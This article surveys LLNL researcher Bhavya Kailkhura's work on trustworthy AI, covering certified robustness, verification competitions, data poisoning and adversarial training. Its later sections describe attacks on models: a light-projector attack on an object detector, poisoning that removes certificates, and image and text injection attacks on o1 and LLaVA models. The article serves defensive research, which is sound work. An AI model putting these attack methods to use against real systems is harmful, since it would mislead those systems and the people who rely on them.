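# Bhavya Kailkhura of Lawrence Livermore: research on trustworthy AI and public views

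## Who is Bhavya Kailkhura, and what does he say AI needs before it can be trusted with high-stakes work?

Bhavya Kailkhura is a computer scientist at the Center for Applied Scientific Computing (CASC) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California. He works on making machine-learning systems reliable enough for scientific and national-security use. LLNL is one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories and serves the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear stockpile. LLNL lists stockpile modernization, fusion research, materials discovery and energy resilience among its uses of artificial intelligence.

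LLNL describes many of its most important applications as "high regret", meaning that a faulty decision can endanger people or cost a great deal. Kailkhura gives automated threat recognition, asteroid detection and the security of critical infrastructure as examples in *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a summary of a project he led. In an application like online advertising, by contrast, a model's mistake means only that some people see an irrelevant advertisement, according to LLNL's *Assured and robust…or bust* (2022).

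### From falsified sensor data to Livermore

Kailkhura grew up in a remote Himalayan region of India. According to LLNL's profile of him, *Shaping the future of responsible AI for national security and scientific discovery*, he devised ways to store and purify water with local materials, which led to a meeting with the scientist A.P.J. Abdul Kalam, then India's president. He finished a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at 19 and moved to Syracuse University in New York State for graduate study. His LLNL staff page lists his 2016 doctoral thesis, "Distributed Inference and Learning with Adversarial Data", which won the university's prize for an outstanding dissertation.

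The thesis belongs to a field that predates the current interest in neural networks. A group of sensors watches for something, such as a radio signal, and each sensor reports what it detects to a centre that makes the decision. Some sensors may be "Byzantine", the field's term for those that an adversary has taken over and that send false reports. Suppose each sensor detects correctly with probability *p*, but a fraction *α* of them report the opposite of what they detect, and the centre cannot tell which ones they are. A report is then right with probability (1 − *α*)*p* + *α*(1 − *p*). When *α* reaches one half, this probability is one half whatever the value of *p*, so the reports are no more useful to the centre than a coin toss.

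Kailkhura came to LLNL as an intern in 2015, returned as a postdoctoral researcher in 2016 and became a staff scientist in 2018. He now sits on the council of the laboratory's Data Science Institute and leads its "Safe and Responsible AI" subject area. Much of the work he is known for at LLNL came from a project under the Laboratory Directed Research and Development programme, which funds research the laboratory chooses itself. He continued to study almost the same problem as he had at Syracuse, which was how to reach a reliable decision when somebody may have tampered with the data.

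### Perturbations, shifts, tests and proofs

A neural network receives a small colour photograph of a stop sign, 32 pixels by 32, as a list of 3,072 numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value on a scale from 0 to 1. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to those numbers, chosen to make the network misclassify the sign, for example as a speed limit. A person still sees a stop sign in the altered picture.

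Researchers limit how much an attacker can change an image by setting a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any one value. A common budget is 8/255, or about 3% of the value's range, so every change *δᵢ* must satisfy |*δᵢ*| ≤ 8/255.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Fog, dusk or a cheaper camera would shift the stop-sign pictures without anyone intending harm. Kailkhura uses the term broadly, to cover both deliberately crafted perturbations and natural corruption, and writes that models behave in a "highly unpredictable manner" under either.

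The usual way to judge a network is to run it on labelled pictures set aside for testing and count the correct answers. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures drawn at random, one can be 95% confident that its error rate on pictures from the same source is below about 0.1%. But that estimate doesn't cover pictures an attacker has altered, and nobody can test every possible alteration. With a budget of 8/255 and ordinary 8-bit colour, each of the 3,072 numbers in a photograph can take up to 17 values, so a single photograph has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. Trying known attacks covers a tiny part of them, and even if those attacks fail, a better one might succeed.

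Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that, for a given input *x*, every *δ* within the budget leaves the network's answer the same. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. The guarantee holds only for that input and that budget, so a proof about changes of up to 8/255 does not cover a sign half hidden by snow.

### What Kailkhura has said in public

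Kailkhura's earliest statements on trust in the available record date from May 2021. Datanami's *LLNL Researcher’s Conference Papers Highlight Importance of Data Security to Machine Learning* (2021), a reprint of an LLNL announcement, reported a study in which he and researchers from Tulane University and IBM Research attacked the training data instead of the finished model. In several cases, changes too slight for a person to notice reduced the certified accuracy for a whole class of inputs to zero, even when the victim used training methods designed to give guarantees. Kailkhura concluded that the field had concentrated on algorithms and models and neglected the quality of the training data, and that an adversary who could tamper with the data this way would make years of progress on models useless. He said he wanted "not yet another robustness heuristic but a foolproof system" that would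 hold even against an adversary who knew how it worked.

The same announcement covered a companion study on how much each training example contributes. The study used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory, which is the average improvement an example brings when added to every possible subset of the other examples. A set of *n* examples has 2ⁿ subsets, so nobody can compute this exactly for a large dataset, and the team compared approximations. The fastest, which also performed best overall, substitutes a simple classifier that labels each point from its nearest neighbours. The approximations could also identify mislabelled examples. Kailkhura's longer-term aim was an algorithm that could separate clean data from poisoned data, since human inspection cannot.

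Kailkhura made his fullest case for proof in a 2023 talk to FastML, a research community interested in fast machine learning. In the talk, *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, he described an attack that his LLNL colleagues had built with a light projector. They shone a pattern onto a real scene in front of a camera and made a coffee cup invisible to YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. They could also make the detector report the cup as scissors, and they needed no access to the detection system. The attack shows that adversarial perturbations can work on physical scenes, not only on digital files in a laboratory.

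He then argued that existing ways of validating models create a false sense of security. A good score on a test set does not guarantee good performance on inputs outside it, which can come from an attacker or arise naturally. He said that researchers had broken almost all defences based on rules of thumb soon after they were proposed. He still thought AI could be useful for high-regret applications, arguing that it is possible to design "foolproof" networks. He gave the example of a guarantee that a self-driving car will always stop at a stop sign.

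The method guarantees less than the word suggests. When discussing adversarial changes in his slides, he applies it to shifts that a researcher can model mathematically. The certified accuracies he showed, computed with a tool called auto_LiRPA, were about 32% on one standard set of images and at most 16% on a harder one.

In the talk, Kailkhura also counted a slow decision as a bad one. A network that needs a large computer may be no use on a vehicle, so he wanted models that were small and fast as well as robust. His example was a system for recognizing radio signals from Army vehicles, which his group had made roughly 500 times smaller and 50 times faster. The last slide carries a disclaimer that the authors' opinions do not necessarily reflect those of the US government or the company that runs the laboratory. LLNL takes a similar position on the central point, though, calling for machine-learning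 systems with "rigorous guarantees on robustness, fairness, and privacy".

By August 2024 the subject had become large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. LLNL interviewed him about two papers, one of which was TrustLLM, a broad evaluation of such models. His main point was that nobody can judge trustworthiness from a single property: "You have to look at how the model performs in all the metrics." A model may answer ethical questions sensibly but still be vulnerable to attacks, or protect private data but still invent facts. He added that using AI in national security carries a responsibility to make it safe and secure, and that "we need to be proactive and move quickly." He also said he was confident that researchers would improve powerful models and solve important scientific problems with them, so he was not calling for caution about AI in general.

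The LLNL article tied this work to the White House executive order of October 2023, which it described as focused on AI safety. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The revocation does little to weaken Kailkhura's case, which is based on how models fail and never relied on the order. The laboratory's internal programme also funded much of his research.

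In undated remarks reported in LLNL's profile of him, Kailkhura divides the risks of AI by intention. Adversaries may deliberately exploit a system through cyberattacks or poisoned data. Users may also create risk by accident because they misunderstand how a system works or where it is likely to fail. His 2023 talk largely leaves out this second danger and focuses on threats that come from the input. A proof about a network does not help much if its user thinks the proof covers more than it does. He also says in the profile that as AI becomes more capable, it becomes more important to ask what new risks it brings, since its failures may take unfamiliar forms and people may be unprepared for them.

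Searches for dated talks or interviews by Kailkhura from 2025 and 2026 found none, although he was still publishing papers in 2025.

### The argument, and where it is open to doubt

Kailkhura made these points separately and over several years. Put together, they form an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. In high-regret work a single wrong answer can do serious harm, so the people in charge need to know in advance how a model will behave.

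2. Once in use, a model will meet inputs that differ from its training and test data, either because the world varies or because an adversary wants it to fail.

3. A good test score does not settle how the model will behave on those inputs, and defences without a proof have a poor record.

4. High-regret work therefore needs guarantees. Researchers can try to prove properties of a finished network, or they can train networks in a way that makes such proofs possible. They must also protect the training data, because poisoned data can destroy the guarantee.

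5. Trustworthiness has several parts, and success in one does not ensure success in the others.

6. Users misjudge where AI will fail, and more capable systems may fail in new ways, so the search for failures has to come before deployment.

The claims about unusual inputs and the limits of test scores are the best supported. The projector attack and the poisoning study both showed failures that an ordinary test would have missed. The argument that AI therefore needs guarantees is more doubtful. Tests may be insufficient, but it may also be impossible to prove the things that matter most. A proof needs a property that someone can write down exactly, such as "no pixel moves by more than 8/255." Nobody has yet found a formula for "the answer is truthful" that covers what an LLM might say about chemistry or biology.

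This probably explains a change in his practice. In 2023 he told an audience that test sets give false security, but in 2024 he discussed the trustworthiness of LLMs on the basis of benchmarks, which are test sets. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to ask for proofs where possible and broad testing elsewhere. He does not explicitly say this in any of these statements, and it would leave the most capable systems with testing, the weaker kind of evidence.

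Some of his colleagues propose a different route to trust. An article in the 2026 edition of LLNL's *CASC Newsletter*, for which Kowshik Thopalli is the contact, also says that capability alone is not enough for the laboratory's mission. But it takes commercial aviation as its example, which earned public confidence through decades of engineering, testing and steady improvement. The comparison is a fair challenge to the view that only proof can earn trust. The article proposes interpretability, meaning methods that let scientists see which concepts a model is using and adjust them. These methods also need more work. When the team examined a leading technique on models that handle images and text, only about one in five of the concepts it found were both understandable and useful for steering the model.

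In these statements, Kailkhura does not specify the certified accuracy, benchmark score or error rate at which a model becomes fit for high-regret use, or how large a perturbation budget a proof should cover. Perhaps no single figure would work for every use, since a missed asteroid and a failed materials experiment are hardly comparable. But without some threshold, his argument is less useful for showing that a system is ready than for showing that it is not.

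### Publications and collaborators

The computer-science bibliography dblp's *Bhavya Kailkhura* listed 1 book, 29 journal articles, 62 conference papers and 98 preprints in April 2025, though many of the preprints are earlier versions of the published papers. The first entries, from 2013, are about sensor networks with Byzantine members. He wrote most of them with Pramod Varshney, also his co-author on the 2018 book on the subject. Attacks on image classifiers and proofs of robustness to them became the main subject around 2019 and 2020, while he also published steadily on materials science. He then turned to language models, and 11 of the 15 conference papers from 2024 concern LLMs or the transformer networks they are built on. His most frequent academic co-author on robustness is Bo Li, who was at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign according to the 2021 announcement and shares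 ten journal or conference publications with him. Kaidi Xu of Drexel University shares nine, and Sijia Liu of Michigan State University shares eight, the earliest from 2015. Zhangyang Wang of the University of Texas at Austin and Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland are more recent co-authors, with four and two publications, nearly all on language models.

His role in this work varies widely. He led the laboratory project on safe and trustworthy machine learning, and he wrote a 2021 paper on very compact networks with one LLNL colleague, James Diffenderfer. On many papers he is one of several laboratory authors on a university-led team. TrustLLM, which Lehigh University led, has about 70 authors, and a 2024 safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons has nearly 100. Kailkhura considers collaboration on this scale necessary. In 2021 Datanami quoted him asking other researchers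 for help against the poisoning attack his team had found, because he doubted that any single group could solve it.

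## Can a neural network be proved safe against small changes to its input?

In an early summary of his LLNL project, "Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning" (20-ERD-014), Kailkhura described the aim as "certified safety", meaning models with guaranteed robustness and statistical methods for examining and debugging models after training. In the final summary, he divided the work into certification (proving properties of a finished network) and assured design (training a network so that such proofs succeed). The final summary lists 16 publications.

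*Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for perturbation analysis and a free software library, auto_LiRPA, short for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis". Kaidi Xu of Northeastern University, Zhouxing Shi of Tsinghua University and Huan Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles contributed equally as lead authors. Kailkhura is the seventh of nine authors and the only one from LLNL.

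### How auto_LiRPA builds a proof

An image classifier scores every class and picks the one with the highest score. The margin is the correct class's score minus a rival's, so the classifier is right when the margin against every rival is positive. Certifying an image means proving that these margins stay positive under every allowed change. Finding the exact lowest margin is usually intractable, and early exact methods had difficulty even with small networks for reading handwritten digits. auto_LiRPA instead computes a guaranteed underestimate of the lowest margin. A positive underestimate proves that the true margin is positive, but a negative one is inconclusive.

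Most of a network's operations are linear and easy to bound, but its nonlinear units are harder. The most common of these is the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero, so ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0). The method has four steps.

1. For each ReLU, find a range from *l* to *u* that contains its input under every permitted change.

2. Replace the ReLU with two straight lines, one that never lies above it and one that never lies below it. If the range is entirely positive or entirely negative, the ReLU is already a straight line there. If the range includes zero, the upper line is *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*), and the lower line can be *az* for any slope *a* from 0 to 1.

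3. Start from the margin and work back through the network, putting a line in place of each ReLU. To keep the result an underestimate, use the lower line where the ReLU raises the margin and the upper line where it reduces the margin. This ends in a linear formula, **w**·**x** + *b*, that never exceeds the true margin.

4. Find the formula's lowest value. If the original image is **x**₀ and no number in it may move by more than *ε*, the lowest value is **w**·**x**₀ + *b* − *ε*(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …). If this is positive for every rival class, the image has a certificate.

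A network with a single input *x* between −1 and 1 shows why the lines matter. Let its margin be *m*(*x*) = 0.8 + ReLU(*x*) − *x*. The simplest approach is to bound each term separately. ReLU(*x*) is at least 0 and −*x* is at least −1, so *m* ≥ 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2, which doesn't prove that the margin is positive. This bound is too low because the two terms can't reach their minimums at the same input. ReLU(*x*) is 0 only when *x* is zero or negative, while −*x* is −1 only when *x* is 1.

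A sloping line keeps the two terms connected. Since ReLU(*x*) ≥ *ax*, the margin is at least 0.8 − (1 − *a*)*x*, which is lowest at *x* = 1, where it equals *a* − 0.2. With *a* = 1 the bound is 0.8, which is the true minimum and proves that the answer is correct over the whole range. With *a* = 0.5 the bound is 0.3, which also proves it. With *a* = 0 the bound is again −0.2, and the proof fails. The network is the same each time, so whether the proof succeeds depends only on the choice of line. A common rule from earlier work sets *a* to 1 if *u* is larger than the size of *l*, and to 0 otherwise. Here the two are equal, so the rule would set *a* to 0 and the proof would fail.

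Xu and colleagues work through a slightly larger example, a network with two hidden layers. Bounding each operation separately places the network's output between −56 and 32. Working backwards through the network with straight-line bounds narrows this range to between −42 and about 24.

Before 2020, researchers had to derive and program bounds of this kind separately for each type of network. auto_LiRPA automates this by following the network's computation graph, the map of which operation feeds into which, much as standard software does when it calculates the derivatives needed for training. Researchers could then apply certified training to several complicated designs for the first time, including the transformer.

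### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

Ordinary training rarely produces a network that this method can certify. When Xu and colleagues trained one kind of text classifier in the usual way, they could certify fewer than 1% of its answers against the replacement of a single word. So they also used the bounds during training. The bounds are differentiable, which makes it possible to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect them. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the highest loss (the measure of error) that the bounds allow.

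Earlier versions bounded the margin for each class separately, so the amount of computation grew with the number of classes. The team's solution, "loss fusion", treats the loss as the network's output and bounds that one number. Training then took roughly three to five times as long as ordinary training, whether there were 10 classes or 200. Without loss fusion, the 200-class networks did not fit in the memory of the team's four graphics cards.

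### How much can the method certify?

Kailkhura's 2023 slides give certified accuracies of about 32% for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and at most 16% for "ImageNet". The paper reports the same results as error rates, which match the slides when subtracted from 100%. But the "ImageNet" results come from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version with smaller images and 200 classes instead of 1,000. The team also tested all 1,000 classes, again with shrunken images, and reached a certified accuracy under 9%. The table gives the network with the highest certified accuracy on each set.

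| Image set | Pixels | Classes | Budget | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under a standard attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 10 | 8/255 | 46.3% | 35.7% | 33.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 200 | 1/255 | 27.8% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Downscaled ImageNet | 64 × 64 | 1,000 | 1/255 | 16.2% | 10.3% | 8.7% |

The true share of images that a network classifies correctly under every permitted change lies between the last two columns. On CIFAR-10 those columns differ by only 2.3 points, so loose bounds explain little of the low score. Most of the loss comes from the networks themselves, because training them to be provable greatly reduces their accuracy on unaltered images. Networks with ordinary training classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

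The slides make the opposite mistake for language, understating the results. A table headed as certified accuracy gives 23.4% for an LSTM, an older type of text network, and 22.6% for a transformer, but these are error rates. The paper's certified accuracies are 76.6% and 77.4%. They are for classifiers that judge whether a short text is positive or negative, when an attacker may swap up to six words for listed synonyms. The guarantee lowered the transformer's ordinary accuracy by only about 3.5 points. This is the method's best result, but an attacker limited to listed synonyms has far less freedom than someone typing into a chatbot.

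Later training methods have helped more on some tasks than on others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a best certified accuracy of 28.4% on Tiny-ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, up from 15.9% in 2020. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best was 35.5%, a gain of only two points in six years. The verification program ran out of time on 1.3% of those CIFAR-10 images, at 1,000 seconds each, so even a perfect verifier could not have raised the figure above 37%. The best network reached 66% with a budget of 2/255, so a certified accuracy is hard to interpret without its budget.

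### α,β-CROWN and the verification competitions

The verifier in those tests, α,β-CROWN, uses auto_LiRPA for its basic bounds and improves on them in two main ways. It searches for good slopes instead of using a fixed rule, which would make the proof succeed in the one-input example. If that is not enough, it divides the problem into cases. In the example, one case is *x* ≥ 0, where ReLU(*x*) equals *x* and the margin is exactly 0.8. The other is *x* ≤ 0, where ReLU(*x*) is 0 and the margin is 0.8 − *x*, which is at least 0.8. Splitting tightens the bounds, but each additional ReLU that is split can double the number of cases, which is why hard images take so long.

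α,β-CROWN won the 2022 competition against ten other tools, as Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022) report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*. It settled 950 problems, with 723 proofs and 227 counterexamples, while the runner-up settled 812. The problems included image classification, database indexing and predicting when aircraft parts will wear out. The developers and advisers came from five US universities. Xu, Shi and Zhang were among them, but nobody from LLNL was. Kailkhura's share in the victory is thus his part in the underlying library, and his slides accurately describe the winner as built upon it.

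In his slides, he also credits α,β-CROWN with the best performance on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. In the competition's results, it came second, settling 185 of the 186 problems, while a tool called nnenum settled all of them. This part of the contest did not count towards the score. α,β-CROWN came first on a set of control tasks that included an aircraft rejoining a formation, because it was faster than three other tools that solved the same 296 problems.

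ACAS Xu is closer to a high-regret application than classifying photographs of ships and frogs is. The properties cover whole ranges of flight conditions and are ones an engineer might want to guarantee. But each network has only five inputs and 300 neurons, whereas even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values.

The tool again ranked first in 2025, out of seven, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and still relied on auto_LiRPA. A new technique, which discards parts of a problem that the tool has already settled, more than halved the running time on some proofs about control systems. In 2026 the tool ranked first of 13 with 2,344 points, narrowly ahead of Vibecheck, a new tool from Stony Brook University, which scored 2,279. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", a term for software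 that people produce by instructing an AI model.

The field has moved towards more realistic tasks, but in scaled-down versions. The 2026 contest included a benchmark based on a detector from the YOLO family, which also includes the detector in LLNL's projector attack. To make proofs feasible, the α,β-CROWN team replaced most of the benchmark's detector with a much smaller network and used 52-by-52-pixel images. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

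### Is "foolproof" the right word?

Kailkhura's strong reply to anyone disappointed by these percentages is that an attacker cannot fool the network on the certified images "regardless of the amount of compute" spent on the attack. This is correct, and no test can offer that guarantee. A valid certificate that Xu and colleagues computed in 2020 still holds against attackers in 2026.

But a well-funded attacker does not have to keep changes within the size the proof covers, and could put a sticker on a stop sign or project a bright pattern onto it. Researchers can also model some other changes, such as rotations. The word "foolproof" omits a caveat in the 2020 paper, which warns that "in real-world an adversary (or nature) may not adhere to our assumptions".

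Developers can certify a thousand photographs of stop signs, but a self-driving car will encounter new ones, and the certified accuracy on the thousand is only a statistical estimate of how the network will do on those. The car could run the verifier on each new picture, if it had time, but without the right answer, the result would show only that small changes do not alter the network's answer. A network that called every picture a stop sign would always pass that check. The method therefore cannot guarantee that a car will always stop at a stop sign, which is Kailkhura's example. That guarantee would need a mathematical description of every picture that contains a stop sign.

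The verifier is also software and can have bugs. In 2026 the competition's organizers recorded 94 wrong or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from α,β-CROWN. Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their analysis while the network runs on rounded numbers. In the long term, the organizers want each tool to produce a proof along with its result.

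"Certified within a stated budget" would be more accurate than "foolproof", because the proof covers only input changes within a set limit. That may be close to what an engineer needs for a small control network with a few measured inputs, but attackers and weather can change an outdoor camera's images in too many ways that the limit doesn't cover.

### Corrupted training data

A certificate describes a network that has already been trained. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) showed that someone who tampers with the training data can reduce the number of certificates the finished network earns. Kailkhura's 2021 warning about data quality was based on this study. Akshay Mehra of Tulane University was the lead author, and the LLNL project provided part of the funding.

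They attacked randomized smoothing, a certification method that works on larger networks than many others do. It adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the answer that the network gives most often. The larger that answer's share, the larger the certified radius, the distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer.

Older poisoning attacks, which aim to make a network less accurate, did little damage to networks trained for certification. Mehra and colleagues instead looked for slight changes to one class of training images that would shrink that class's certified radius. For ships in CIFAR-10, with the simplest of three training methods, the average radius fell from 0.52 to 0.06, and the share of ships with a correct and certified answer fell from 86% to 27%. The paper's summary gives the reduction in average radius as more than 30%, but in the main results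 it ranged from 25% to 89% across 15 combinations of training method, noise level and image set. Data altered to defeat one training method also weakened networks trained with another.

The poisoning reduces the number of certificates and shrinks their radii, but the remaining certificates are still valid. A developer who measured the radius for each class on clean images could notice the damage. An average over all ten classes would hide much of it, and a developer who had never trained on clean data would have no baseline for comparison. The experiments used only CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits because the attack required too much computation for ImageNet. They also covered only randomized smoothing, so they do not show how far the same tampering would weaken auto_LiRPA's bounds.

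Certification can extend to the training data. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes how researchers adapted randomized smoothing by treating training and prediction as one function whose input is the whole training set. The certificate guarantees that a prediction would have been the same if an attacker had changed up to a certain amount of the data. Kailkhura's project also produced a paper on such guarantees for systems that learn to act from recorded experience. These certificates also cover only a limited amount of change, and a developer who collects data from the internet may not know how much of it someone has changed.

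## Do larger models and more computing power make AI harder to fool?

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has barely risen since 2020. Most other AI abilities have improved far more, largely because developers built bigger models, trained them on more data and spent more on computing. Kailkhura and his colleagues have studied whether these changes also make a model harder to fool. They attack a network or corrupt its inputs, then count how many answers stay correct. Unlike certified accuracy, this measure doesn't rely on a proof.

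### Smaller networks can hold up as well

Kailkhura's group began by making networks smaller. In *Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2021) started with a network of random weights, which they left untrained. Their algorithm scored every connection, adjusted the scores using the training images, and deleted the lowest-scoring connections. It also reduced each remaining weight to a plus or minus sign, with one scale factor per layer, so that a weight took up one bit instead of 32. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 94.8% of test images correctly with 2.2 million weights. A network of the same design with 11.2 million trained, full-precision weights reached 93.02%. In the hypothesis, "robustness" means resistance to this drastic rounding rather than to an attacker.

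In *A Winning Hand*, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) then tested compressed networks on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the CIFAR-10 test set with 15 common corruptions such as noise, blur and bad weather. Earlier researchers had found that pruning lowered accuracy on corrupted images by as much as 40%, while accuracy on clean images barely changed. The LLNL team compressed five network designs with six methods each, removing between 50% and 95% of the weights.

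The two traditional methods, which prune a network during or after ordinary training, again made it less accurate on corrupted images. The other four matched or beat the full-size network on those images. Two of the four retrain the network after each round of pruning, and the other two search a random network for connections worth keeping, as in the earlier study. Ensembles of compressed networks reached 92.75% accuracy on the corrupted images, a record at the time.

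This doesn't mean that small networks are naturally more robust. With the random-network methods, heavy pruning worked better when the original network was larger, so size helped during the search even though the finished network didn't need to be large. Testing with noise and fog is also milder than testing against an attacker who looks for the worst permitted change.

### What scale achieves against an attacker

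Deliberate attacks are the subject of Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The four authors, all from LLNL, used adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. Training looks for the weights *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δᵢ*| ≤ 8/255 of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

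Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f* the network and *L* the loss. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who wants the permitted change *δ* that does the most harm. The outer minimum represents the developer, who adjusts the weights to limit that harm. Finding the worst *δ* exactly is impractical, so the team approximated it in ten steps. Each step moved every pixel value slightly in the direction that raised the loss, then pulled back any value that exceeded the budget. A round of this training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

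CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so the team generated hundreds of millions of artificial ones at seven levels of quality. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical gap between artificial and real images that is zero when the two match. After more than 200 training runs, they fitted a formula that predicts a network's loss on test images:

*L* = *A*/*N*^0.24 + *B*/*D*^0.23 + *E*

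*N* is the number of weights and other parameters in the network, and *D* is the number of training images. *A* is 6.69. *B* and *E* depend on data quality: *B* is 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28, and *E* is 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16. *E* is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become.

The team's best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, counting repeats, with an FID of roughly 1.65. For these values, the formula gives a loss of about 0.70, with 0.06 from limited size, 0.08 from limited data and 0.56 from the floor. Scaling therefore can't remove most of the remaining loss, and it reduces the rest slowly. Halving the size term takes a network 18 times larger, and halving the data term takes 20 times more images. Doing both would multiply the computation by more than 360.

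Perfect artificial images would lower the minimum loss to 0.48, which the team converts to a maximum accuracy of about 90% under attack. For the best artificial images they had, the maximum is about 84%. They estimate that reaching human level, which they also put near 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time about 3,000 years. The best network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude. It is a sign that the 2024 methods are extremely inefficient rather than a forecast of how much computing power robustness will require.

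The fitted formula helped the team use computing power better. Their best network classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, up from a previous best of 71.07%. A smaller network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59%, beating the 70.69% of an earlier record-holder that had 267 million parameters and used the same computing power for training. The earlier team had built too large a network and trained it on too few images. In LLNL's account of the study, Bartoldson warns that "a larger model may have more vulnerabilities", and that extra computing power might not help it resist attacks.

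On April 2, 2026, the 73.71% network still led RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defences of this kind. The runner-up added a component to that network and scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. The leaderboard's top score rose from 44% in 2018 to 67% in 2021 and 71% in 2023, so progress is slowing. All these figures come from one small set of images, and the LLNL team fitted its formula to a single family of networks.

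### When the attack changes the picture

The 90% ceiling could result from a flaw in the formula used by Bartoldson and three colleagues, or from the images themselves. To check, the team asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Some attacks had turned a horse into something that most people would call a dog, and others had blurred the object beyond recognition.

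The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters named the right class, or if one did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters made the same wrong choice.

Under attack, the network correctly classified 7,371 of the 10,000 test images. To calculate the human score, the team assumed that people would get all of those right too. On the remaining 2,629, the three people were right about 1,675 times on average, which brings the human total to 9,046, or 90.46%. Leaving out the 727 invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

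The close match between the human figure of 90.46% and the predicted ceiling is suggestive, but the human figure is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. They also misjudged more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so the attack did not cause all their mistakes. The finding that some images are invalid is firmer, because anyone can inspect them. A budget of 8/255 is supposed to guarantee that the right answer stays the same, but on pictures this small it sometimes does not. This also affects certificates, since a proof that the network's answer never changes is not reassuring where the answer should change.

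### Does longer reasoning help?

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing power, so a defence that doesn't need it would be attractive. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) proposed using more compute at inference instead, by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. They gave o1-preview and o1-mini arithmetic problems that included a marked passage to ignore, which an attacker filled with text meant to produce a wrong answer. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Human testers needed 11 attempts on average to break o1-preview at its lowest reasoning setting and almost 23 at its highest.

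Longer reasoning made little difference when an attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it looked innocent, because the rules on such requests are ambiguous. It also helped much less with images. Zaremba and colleagues tested o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts images, on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the attacks succeeded 46% of the time with little reasoning and 39% with the most. These figures count any wrong label as a success, so they include some ordinary mistakes.

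McDonald and colleagues, four of the five from LLNL, call their explanation the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH). Bartoldson proposed the hypothesis, and Kailkhura suggested comparing how attacks differ between models of varying robustness. The hypothesis is that extra inference compute helps more when the training data already resembles the components of the attacked data. Reasoning can only work with what the model has extracted from the picture, so if the attack has corrupted that, more reasoning builds on the error.

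In one of their examples, three models described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then guessed the species from each description. A model without adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" however long it reasoned. The most robust model described a black bird, possibly a duck. Claude answered "redshank" when it reasoned little and correctly answered "American coot" when it reasoned more.

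The main experiments compared the same three LLaVA models, which answer questions about images. In one test, the image showed baseball players with an insult written across it, and the attacker altered pixels to make the model repeat the insult. The team then added a security instruction telling the model to ignore any text in the image. They measured the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the insult. In another test, the attacker tried to make the model misreport an object's shape, color or texture, while the prompt repeated a sentence containing the right answer up to five times.

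| Model | Adversarial training | Average score under attack | Attacker's loss without and with the instruction | Effect of the instruction | Attack steps needed with no repeats and with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 1.0 | 2.0; attack succeeded | Negative | 6.2; 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 20.1 | 7.0; 7.2 | Neutral | 6.7; 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Heavy | 61.5 | 12.4; 21.1 | Positive | 25.4; 63.2 |

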